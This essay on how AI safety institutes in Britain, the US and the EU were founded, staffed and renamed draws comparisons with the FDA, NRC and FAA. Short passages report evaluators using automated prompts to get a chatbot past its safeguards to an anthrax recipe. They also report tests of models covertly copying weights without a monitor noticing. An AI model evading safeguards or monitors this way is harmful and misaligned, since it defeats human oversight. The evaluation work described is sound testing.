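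The Commission's 60-member panel of independent experts held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October (European Commission's *AI scientific panel*). In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what had changed in the companies' safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarised an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

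It is unclear how far the law would support that in these two cases. Both incidents happened during testing, and Constantin reported that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found similar doubts among legal experts in September.

The office also has too few staff for its job. It had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Britain's institute, which has no rules to enforce, has more technical staff than those two teams combined. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. A report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

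Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that was pressing the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". This is a testable prediction about imprinting. On Touzet's timetable, the formative period ends by about February 2027. If the office has more staff and clearer law in 2032 but is still asking questions and rarely evaluating models or imposing fines, the prediction will look right. If it becomes stricter as soon as it gets the staff, the early months mattered less. Political pressure could also explain early caution, because President Trump had threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it fined Google under a different law.

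### From safety to measurement

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India and China were not among them. The members described themselves as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety, and they had already run a first joint testing exercise. NIST announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images.

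Members of the network did not need their own institutes. Australia joined through its industry department, and research bodies such as CSIRO's Data61 did technical work for the network's third joint exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources).

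In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gave the official explanation that the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The politics of the word "safety" were probably a factor too, since the British and American members had both removed it from their names earlier that year.

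The membership did not change with the rebrand. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members that had met in San Francisco. The practical work also seems to have changed little. At a later meeting in Seoul, members continued to develop shared best practice for evaluations, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The new name describes the members' existing joint work more accurately than the old one did, but it omits the purpose of that work.

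The network makes imprints harder to identify because its members compare methods and publish joint guidance, and so may become more alike each year. If two institutes test agents the same way in 2030, they may have learned the method from each other long after their founding.

### A shared period, copying or similar tasks?

The EU AI Office began in the same few months as the other institutes but has enforcement powers they lack, so the period alone does not explain why the others are alike. A defender of Stinchcombe could reply that founders work with what they have locally, and Brussels had an AI law nearly ready, while Sunak and Raimondo had none. That is sensible, but it makes national law the explanation for the difference in powers, and the global mood of 2023 explains only why so many governments acted at once.

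Similar tasks explain much of the day-to-day resemblance. Anyone who tests advanced models needs engineers, computing power and access to the models, whether they work in London, Brussels or a nonprofit such as METR. But a body that does testing need not be powerless. Medicines regulators, for example, assess drug trials and can refuse to let a drug be sold.

Copying is the remaining explanation, and the best one for the common name and much of the common form. Britain had a working taskforce before anyone else had an institute, and several governments used the summits that followed Bletchley to announce their own plans. South Korea is the most informative case. Its legislators were about to pass an AI law and could have combined testing with enforcement, as the EU did, but it adopted the first-wave arrangement of a technical institute without powers. It may have had its own reasons, such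 as keeping companies willing to share information with the testers, so the case is only suggestive evidence of copying.

The American institute is harder to classify because nobody can cleanly separate imitation of the British one from a common response to the same events. The two institutes appeared in the same week, after months of contact between their governments. However, the Americans themselves chose to place theirs inside NIST.

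The governments that copied Britain's AI institute had little evidence that the model worked. Britain's institute was three months old when Japan set up its own. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations imitate others most when they are unsure what to do, and few policy areas were as uncertain as AI.

Copying also reduces the number of independent cases, which anthropologists call Galton's problem. If ten villages share a custom because nine learned it from the first, they are not ten separate pieces of evidence about what causes the custom. Similarly, if most national institutes lack legal powers because they followed Britain, their similarity may largely reflect one set of decisions in London in 2023. Comparisons are more informative where founders chose differently, as with Britain's generous budget and America's small one, or the EU's law and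 Britain's reliance on consent.

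## Do the first staff fix how an oversight body works?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine, has a staffing record more than a century long. It grew out of the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry, and its first experts were chemists. The bureau's chief, Harvey Wiley, campaigned for the national food and drug law that Congress passed in 1906 and was then responsible for enforcing it.

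The 1906 law banned adulterated products and false labels, so enforcing it mostly took a chemist's skill at finding out what was in a bottle. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels covered what a medicine contained but not claims that it cured cancer. Congress banned false claims of a cure the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test the mixture first. FDA inspectors could seize it mainly because the label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it had none. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

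In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA's control over medicines, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces what followed. The agency had been recruiting pharmacologists, who study what drugs do inside living bodies. These recruits wanted evidence the chemists had not asked for, such as animal tests at several doses and careful observation of patients. Carpenter found that reviewers also began asking whether drugs worked, although the 1938 law mentioned only safety. They reasoned that a useless drug for a serious illness is unsafe because the patient goes without a better one.

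Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had helped investigate the 1937 poisonings as a student, joined the FDA in 1960. One of her first assignments was thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the evidence of its safety was thin and kept asking for more until news arrived that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, a standard FDA reviewers had already been partly applying.

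Carpenter explains the FDA's growing power by its reputation, meaning what doctors, companies, journalists and legislators believed about its abilities. These audiences came to respect the decisions of its expert staff, and legislators were then willing to give the agency more authority. Companies also deferred to it on matters where it could not have forced them. The FDA's vocabulary eventually spread as well, and researchers in many countries still divide drug trials into the three phases that its 1963 regulations defined.

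The chemists who first staffed the FDA did not fix how it works. Their idea of evidence gave way once a new law needed people with other skills. The pharmacologists' idea lasted, but the law has required it since 1962, so present law already explains why the FDA still uses it. The better conclusion is that staff who arrived around a refounding had a long influence because they got their methods into legislation.

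A sceptic could credit the two drug disasters instead. They clearly mattered, but thalidomide harmed far more children in Britain than in America, and Britain responded with a voluntary scheme for vetting new drugs, which a statutory system replaced only in the 1970s. A disaster doesn't determine what a government does about it. (The two governments differed in much besides their drug reviewers, of course.)

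### Old staff at a new nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a more direct test, because Congress created a new organisation with existing staff. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission largely to end its dual mandate to promote nuclear power and police its safety. When the NRC opened in January 1975, the old commission's regulatory staff moved there and brought their licensing procedures and engineering habits with them.

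One habit was to concentrate on equipment. Reviewers asked whether a reactor's safety systems could cope with a severe accident, typically a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. They paid less attention to small leaks and control room operators, even though the NRC's own 1975 study of reactor risks had identified both as important.

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. A commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that people had been so preoccupied with equipment that they played down the human element. It also concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not ensure safety with the organisation, staff and attitudes it then had.

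This is fair evidence that inherited staff can carry a way of working into a body with a new name and a new legal purpose. It's weaker evidence of an imprint, because Kemeny's commission found the same preoccupation throughout the nuclear industry, so new recruits might have arrived with it anyway. The habit also changed under pressure. In 1980 the NRC set up a division for human factors (the study of how people use equipment and make mistakes with it) and tightened the requirements for training operators.

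### How long does a staff mix last?

A simple model separates the effect of an oversight body's first staff from the effect of how it hires. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real institute.

Let *s* be the share of staff who came from AI companies, and *m* the same share among everyone outside the body who could do the work. Each year a fraction *q* of the staff leave at random, and the body replaces them all. The mix of recruits is a weighted average of the current staff mix, with weight *a*, and the outside labour market, with weight 1 − *a*. Recruits match the market if *a* is 0 and the current staff if *a* is 1.

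Next year's share is then

*s′ = (1 − q)s + q[as + (1 − a)m]*

Subtracting *m* from both sides gives the gap between the staff and the market:

*s′ − m = [1 − q(1 − a)](s − m)*

The gap is therefore multiplied by 1 − *q*(1 − *a*) each year, which gives it a half-life of ln 2 / −ln[1 − *q*(1 − *a*)] years. If 30% of staff leave each year (*q* = 0.3), the half-life is about 1.9 years when *a* is 0 and about 11 years when *a* is 0.8.

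| Staff leaving each year | Half-life if *a* = 0 | If *a* = 0.5 | If *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years | 13.5 years | 34 years |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 4.3 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 2.4 years | 6.6 years |

Suppose an institute opens with 60% of its staff from AI companies, when only 20% of qualified people outside the institute work for such companies. With 30% annual turnover, about 17% of the original staff remain after five years. If recruits resemble the outside pool, people from AI companies then make up 27% of the staff. If hiring mostly copies the institute's existing mix, they make up 49%, even though the same number of original staff have left.

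Hiring rules therefore matter more than individual founders. Letting the first team choose its successors does more to preserve its character than persuading it to stay another year. Waiting for the founders to leave is a poor plan for a government that dislikes the original mix of staff, unless the government also changes how the body recruits.

An outsider could estimate *a* from a few years of hiring records. It equals the company share among recruits minus *m*, divided by *s* − *m*. In the example, if 52% of the first year's recruits came from companies, *a* would be (52 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.8. The value of *m* depends on who counts as qualified, which is hard to decide.

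The model leaves out growth. If the institute doubled in a year, it would hire far more people than it lost, and with *a* at 0.8 the gap would shrink by 13% that year instead of 6%. The model also treats departures as random, which they seldom are, because the people with the best outside offers tend to leave first. The mix of staff is only a rough guide to how a body works, since the first head of testing may write procedures that a hundred later recruits follow, whatever their backgrounds.

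### Whom Britain hired

Britain's institute has recruited from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. To compete for these recruits, it needed exemptions from normal civil service practice. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule that civil service jobs are filled through fair and open competition, explains how the institute got the main exemption in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024, the institute told the commission that the specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying.

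The two bodies devised "class approvals", which let the institute appoint a limited number of people without open competition if the roles and interviews met agreed conditions. After monitoring the pilot, the Civil Service Commission raised the institute's allowance and then offered the approach to other organisations. A hiring rule that a young body negotiated in its first year or so is now spreading through an old civil service, the reverse of what imprinting theory would predict.

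Candidates for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments and sit two to four interviews, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. Existing specialists are the obvious people to judge these assessments, and hiring without open competition makes it easier to recruit acquaintances. Both practices would raise *a*. Drawing the first recruits from a wide mix of employers counteracts this, because their acquaintances then come from several places.

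Pay is the most obvious constraint. Technical recruits get a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which the civil service uses to pay scarce specialists more. Even with the allowance, staff below the senior leadership could earn at most £145,000 in May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". The pay cap probably selects for people who care about the work or have already made their money, and it gives everyone else a reason to leave after a while.

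Some of that turnover is due to temporary appointments. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) records that the institute's head of testing was appointed temporarily, with a 24-month limit. If all staff left after two years, *q* would be about 0.5, but some will get permanent posts.

Security vetting limits who can do which work. The institute can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs, but the two more common levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that these requirements can keep foreign experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. He also criticised rigid promotion structures and said that hiding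 candidates' names can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. As more of the institute's work involves national security, the residence rule may change the makeup of its staff more than any founder's preference does.

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute had roughly 100 employees. The full headcount is probably higher, because the institute reports at least that many technical staff alone. Neither figure measures how many people leave each year.

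Turnover among the leaders is easier to follow, and it has been high. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page named five:

- Adam Beaumont, interim director, formerly the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency
- Jade Leung, chief technology officer, from OpenAI
- Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind
- Chris Summerfield, research director, an Oxford academic who had also worked at DeepMind
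- Ian Hogarth, the chair, a technology investor

By the end of November at least three of the five had left those posts. De Zoete and Burnikell were the directors, and the institute's website listed Irving as its former chief scientist. The Cabinet Office announced that Leung had given up full-time work in September for personal reasons and taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford alongside the role of vice-chair. In October the AI Security Institute was inviting expressions of interest in the job of research director.

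The replacements came from the same circle. Henry de Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak on AI while the government was setting the institute up, and Burnikell had been there from the start. Oliver Ilott, the civil servant who was the institute's first director, now leads the government's new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), and Leung advises that taskforce on security. So *q* and *a* both look high at the top. The individuals change jobs quickly, but the circle they come from has lasted through two changes of prime minister. A handful of people over three years is too few to show that the circle will last, but selective hiring should produce this kind of continuity.

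### Departures in Washington

The American institute also started with both outside specialists and government officials. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, led its work on AI safety. Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office.

That month Fortune (2025) relayed reports that NIST was about to dismiss as many as 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees. The administration was targeting people still on probation, whom a federal agency can dismiss most easily. A new body has many such employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as "gutted", which was premature, since it survived under another name. But the episode suggests that in government, the founding staff may be the easiest to remove because they are new, a risk that the blueprint studies could not have detected because they looked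 at companies.

The director of NIST's information technology laboratory told CyberScoop in 2026 that NIST has since lost more than 700 positions, many through resignations and voluntary departures. The laboratory lost about 89 people in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, and has 289 left. The AI centre reports separately to NIST's director, so these figures show the conditions around it and not its own turnover.

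In December 2025 the centre, by then called CAISI, invited AI experts to join as federal employees, guest researchers or collaborators from nonprofits (NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*). By the end of September 2026 none of the six teams on NIST's *Careers at CAISI* page was hiring. In July Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's staff at more than three times the centre's, which implies the centre has a few dozen people. Its funding has been flat for three years, according to FedScoop, although in July a congressman proposed raising it to $100 million.

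The turnover model does not apply to a body that stops hiring, because nobody replaces the people who leave. Its mix of staff then depends entirely on who stays. At the American centre, the people who stay are likely to be those with fewer offers from industry or a stronger attachment to the work.

The director's job has changed hands more often than the founders could have planned for. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then out of favour with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gave a milder account, in which the department picked someone else before Burns had finished the hiring formalities.

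Chris Fall, who became the centre's head, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He resigned in July after three months (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Arvind Raman, NIST's director, took over as acting head, and ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

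Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold the stake to avoid a conflict of interest and still chairs the British institute. In the United States, by contrast, a past job at Anthropic was enough to end Burns's appointment as director within days, according to the Post. Whether company experience helps or disqualifies a candidate can evidently depend on current politics, and no founder's hiring preferences would have protected Burns.

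Ordinary government rules also shape who can join. The American centre requires US citizenship, which excludes many of the researchers Britain can hire. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that federal conflict-of-interest rules deter experts who hold shares or options in their employers, especially from short appointments, because selling a stake for a brief government job is unattractive. These rules have a good purpose. They guard against the regulatory capture that could result when staff move between testers and AI companies. They predate the centre by decades, so their effect on its staff is not an imprint of its founding.

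### Do testers look only where they can measure?

Technical recruits may lead a body to focus on what they can measure in a model, as Wiley's chemists focused on what was in the bottle. *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) lists only engineers, scientists and measurement specialists among the people the American centre wanted. Such a team can find out whether a model will help someone break into a network, but it is less likely to ask whether managers ignored a warning before release, or how a hospital's staff will behave once they rely on the model's advice. Wallich told GovInsider that some risks appear only when companies and public agencies are already using a system.

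The record so far gives this worry limited support. The American centre has a team that studies AI in real workplaces, including what users prefer and how much more they get done. Britain's institute studies how AI might manipulate people and how society could withstand its wide adoption, and it published research showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions. These are technical teams looking well beyond the model itself. (They do still look at it through measurement. One of the institute's vacancies in October was for an engineering lead on human influence.)

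When Britain's institute narrowed its focus in 2025, ministers made the decision. The government dropped bias from the institute's work, even though testers can measure bias in a model's outputs quite easily, and over objections from critics such as one whom UKAuthority quoted as "deeply concerned". A few months later the institute began recruiting specialists in AI-enabled cybercrime, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported. Because the remit changed before the staffing did, a later concentration of security experts at the institute would not by itself show that the staff chose its focus.

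An oversight body can also seem uninterested in information that it can't get. The New York Times noted that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. Lawyers and accountants would face the same refusal, though they might contest it more effectively.

The best defence of technical staffing is that generalists could not build the tests or notice when a result was wrong. In one test that the newspaper watched, four specialists checked whether a chatbot would explain how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's latest chatbot. In another test, models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked through a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about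 20 hours.

Generalists may not even be able to hire technical specialists. The Institute for Law & AI found that government hiring managers often lack the knowledge to assess technical candidates. The first few specialists are therefore unusually valuable, because without them nobody at the body can judge the next applicant. A high value of *a* is also partly a consequence of hiring competent staff, at least at the start.

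The defence is convincing about testing, but testing is only part of oversight. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the British institute's technical staff its most critical asset, and they want the institute to help build a wider industry of independent AI testers and to set requirements for firms that check systems used in critical infrastructure. That work calls for people who understand procurement and certification. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the technical staff, which is a good reason to hire other people for the procurement and certification work.

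After Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator kept its engineers and added specialists in how operators read instruments and make mistakes, a subject studied through experiments and measurements. An AI institute could similarly recruit people who study how organisations use software and how accidents happen within those organisations. Britain's institute probably has the resources to do this. The American centre, with a few dozen staff and no open positions, would have to cut some of its model testing to hire them.

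## Do founding mission statements last?

A minister can rename an oversight body in one speech. Rewriting its mission usually takes a committee or a legislature, and changing what its staff do takes longer still, because they have to abandon some tests and build others. The name, the written mission and the work can therefore change at different times. Someone who reads only the mission statement may infer a major change in the work when there was none, or miss a change that nobody wrote down.

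The best long-run evidence comes from American regulators that had a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. Congress later tried to separate the two duties in nuclear power and aviation, so researchers can check whether behaviour changed when the wording of the mandate did.

### Promoting and policing nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission acquired its dual mandate eight years after it was founded. In 1946 the government had a monopoly on nuclear materials, and the new commission's main business was weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 in effect refounded the commission, at a time when Congress wanted a civilian nuclear industry and none yet existed. The act let private companies build and own reactors, and it gave the commission the job of both encouraging and licensing them.

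The two jobs soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's safety advisers wrote that there was not enough information to show that it could run there without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit two months later and at first refused to release the advisers' letter. The reactor partly melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. By the late 1960s, the division that paid for reactor safety research was also developing a new type of reactor, and its head gave the new reactor priority. In public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's experts testified that they doubted whether the emergency cooling systems in existing plants would work as designed.

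In 1974, Congress passed a law that split the Atomic Energy Commission. A new energy research agency took over promoting nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing. Five years later, the Kemeny Commission on Three Mile Island reported that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the NRC regulated. The NRC became much more demanding after the accident, although its mission had not changed since it opened in 1975.

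By 2024 many politicians thought the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had become too demanding. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed that July, gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement so that it included regulating efficiently and not limiting nuclear energy unnecessarily. The old statement had described licensing and regulating so as to give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. The new one, which the NRC adopted in January 2025, describes protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. Critics saw this as a return to the dual mandate of promoting and regulating nuclear power. Supporters replied that needless delay protects nobody and that the legal standard of safety had not changed.

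The NRC has since reviewed some reactors faster, but the new wording is probably not the main reason. The agency had already approved two test reactors in November 2024, about 16 months after the company applied. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to treat facilitating nuclear power as part of its mission. A month later he dismissed one of its commissioners. Deadlines and dismissals probably affect a reviewer more than the wording of a mission statement does.

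### Promoting and policing aviation

The American government's duty to promote flying dates from 1926, when Congress told the Commerce Department to foster an air industry that barely existed. Promoting flying fitted well with regulating its safety then, since few people would buy tickets until crashes became less common. The duty survived several reorganisations and passed into the 1958 law that created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By the 1990s, airlines carried more than 500 million passengers a year in the United States and needed little encouragement. As legal text, the duty is a fairly good example of an imprint, because it had a clear origin and survived for 70 years while the conditions that produced it disappeared.

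On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The transport secretary and the head of the FAA publicly vouched for the airline in the following days. It then emerged that an internal FAA report had suggested in February that the airline might need to requalify for its licence. That October, Congress struck the word "promoting" from the FAA's duties and made safety and security its highest priorities.

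The change was smaller than it sounded. The law still tells the FAA to encourage the development of civil aviation. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they did not intend the FAA to change its organisation or functions, and were addressing a public perception of conflict.

The FAA did change some of its behaviour. Accident investigators had urged it for years to require fire detectors in the kind of cargo hold where the ValuJet fire started, and it had refused because of the cost. It required them in 1998. The crash, which killed 110 people, explains this change better than the deletion of a word from the FAA's mission does.

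In other respects the FAA stayed close to the airlines. In 2003 it began a programme that treated them as its customers. In 2007 an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying 46 planes that had missed mandatory checks for cracks, and two inspectors took the matter to Congress. The FAA also kept its long-standing practice of letting manufacturers certify parts of their own aircraft after the 1996 law. But closeness also had benefits. The risk of dying on an American airliner fell by about 80% in the decade after the crash, and the FAA credits much of this to voluntary safety work with the airlines.

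In both industries, the promotional text lasted for decades, and removing it had less visible effect than an accident did. This should make people slower to celebrate or mourn when a government rewrites an AI body's mission.

### Three mission statements in three years

Britain's first AI taskforce had something like a dual mandate, to promote AI and to make it safe, until November 2023, when the institute that replaced it kept only the safety work. The separation was only partial, because the same department still oversaw both. It remains partial under the new arrangement, since the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute together in July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Officials who want to protect the institute's testers from promotional pressure therefore have to watch the department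 as well as the institute's mission.

The founders' mission, to "minimise surprise", was the official wording for a year at most. In November 2024, *Our First Year*, by the director, Ilott, and the chief technology officer, Leung, stated the mission as "equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". In the current version, on the UK government website, the mission is to equip them with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". So the biggest rewrite came three months before the institute changed its name, and it got far less attention than the name change.

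People also tend to assume that a body's current mission was its original one. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, says the government set up the institute to understand AI's risks scientifically. That is close to what the founders intended, but it isn't what they wrote. Official text can also be out of date. In October 2026, the institute's homepage still said it was part of the department it had left in July.

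### What changed in February 2025

The February 2025 announcement reads like an attempt to refound the institute. The UK government declared that protecting national security and citizens from crime would "become founding principles" of its approach to AI. It gave the institute a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a publicised partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Kyle (2025) repeated this instruction in a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later.

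The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Only the change on bias was a real cut, since DSIT had planned in 2023 to test for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and to build tools for finding bias in training data. DSIT had not mentioned freedom of speech, and the disclaimer about it may have been for an American audience. On the day Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, Vice President JD Vance said there that European governments, including Britain's, were suppressing speech.

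Kyle wrote in his letter that other programmes in the department would deal with bias, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. So the government moved the work on bias instead of abandoning it. But the critic quoted by UKAuthority was right that the institute had dropped a risk the government had promised it would tackle. A competition that funds solutions is a poor substitute for testing by an institute with early access to the leading models.

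The word "security" also changed its meaning. In DSIT's definitions, AI security meant protecting AI systems from attacks such as theft. In the new name, it mainly means protecting the country from people who misuse AI. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said at the renaming that its focus had been on security "from the start". That is fair under the newer meaning, since the founding plan listed cyber-attacks and weapons first among the things to test. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) interpreted the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to using advanced AI for defence and national security. But the founding plan had already promised to draw on defence and intelligence expertise, so the partnership is better seen as an increase in their involvement than as a new direction.

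### Which British research continued

*Updates on AISI's work* lists the AI Security Institute's posts with their dates, so readers can compare the institute's research before and after the renaming.

| Subject | In the 2023 plan? | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Yes | Tests of leading models (2024) | Simulated attacks with many steps (2026) |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Tests of leading models (2024) | Safeguards for open biological models (2026) |
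| Safeguards | Yes | Principles for testing them (2025) | A new automated way to break them (2026) |
| Loss of control | Yes | Plans for structured safety arguments (2024) | Tests of self-copying (2025) and of companies' monitoring systems (2026) |
| Influence on people | Yes | Study of human-like chatbots (2024) | Large persuasion experiments (2025) |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | A small demonstration (2024) | Outside the remit |
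| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No | None listed | Criminal misuse research (from 2025) |

The institute continued to work on five of the six subjects in its founding plan. The sixth, bias, had never taken up much of its published work. In one of its first demonstrations, in February 2024, the institute found class bias in a chatbot's career advice, but none of the summaries of posts published between then and the renaming mention bias.

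The list also suggests that the institute's focus shifted towards cyber in 2026. The word "cyber" appears in none of the titles from before the renaming or from the rest of 2025, but in nine of the 41 from the first ten months of 2026. Titles are a crude measure, but if the new name had caused the shift, "cyber" should have appeared in them sooner. A more likely cause is that AI models became much better at hacking. The institute found in 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the leading models could complete on their own was doubling every few months.

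The work on crime was new, although it used familiar methods. According to the institute's research agenda, staff and other officials wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as embezzling from an employer without alerting the auditors. They reworded the requests many times and put them to several models. Another AI model then graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. The first tests covered only single written exchanges and measured whether a model would help, not how much its help would matter to a criminal.

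Loss of control is the most informative case because it was politically awkward in early 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, the speech that announced the institute's new name, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". But he kept loss of control over advanced AI in the institute's remit and called it "catastrophic".

The institute did more research on keeping AI systems themselves safe after "safety" was removed from its name. For its study of self-copying, it broke the ability down into smaller skills and wrote 50 tasks to measure them. In one task, a model had to complete an ordinary job while copying out another model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without a second AI model noticing. By February 2026, the institute's grants programme for research on preventing misalignment had reached £27 million with money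 from its partners.

The institute also took up some questions that critics of the renaming feared it would neglect, including jobs. Its research agenda covered threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market, under a programme on society's resilience that was new in 2025. In early 2026 it ran a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks.

Political priorities later moved back towards the founders' concerns. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider how a planned cyber security law could cover AI systems that escape human oversight. The same day, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), gave the institute a significant role in developing technical standards.

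At the end of November the institute's directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models. They wrote that it was highly uncertain how far this would go, in a passage that Burnham read to MPs and Byrne (2026) reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". In 2023 DSIT had listed AI that helps to create more powerful AI as a possible subject for tests. The letter is close to what a body with a mission to "minimise surprise" ought to send, although that phrase had left the official mission two years earlier. But it is weak evidence of an imprint, because AI companies really were using AI this way by late 2026, and a new institute with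 no history would probably have written a similar letter.

### From "AI" to "SI" in Washington

The American centre's mission changed more than Britain's did. In November 2023 the Commerce Department told the US AI Safety Institute to develop standards for safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content. The institute's 2024 strategy covered risks to "national security, public safety, and individual rights". In June 2025 the department renamed it CAISI and published six new tasks for it. SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows technology policy, reproduced the list.

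The six tasks did not include individual rights or the authentication of content. Work on "adversary" systems was now prominent, including the search for back doors and foreign influence. The centre also gained duties to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. These duties bring it closer to a dual mandate, since the same small body now tests American companies' models and argues for those companies' interests abroad.

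Observers immediately disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the new centre continued the institute's "core mission" (quoted by MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard Kennedy School, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation, and found the commerce secretary's language somewhat contradictory.

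The 2026 change is less open to dispute. It replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the name, but the task list NIST publishes under the new name matches the 2025 list almost word for word.

| Task | "AI" replaced by "SI" | Other changes in wording |
|---|---|---|
| Write security guidance and help with voluntary standards | Once | "NIST staff" replaces the Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST organisations |
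| Make voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations | Twice | An added comma |
| Assess American and foreign systems and competition between countries | Three times | None |
| Look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Once | None |
| Coordinate with other federal agencies | Never | None |
| Resist foreign regulation and seek dominance in standards | Once | "NIST staff" replaces the Information Technology Laboratory |

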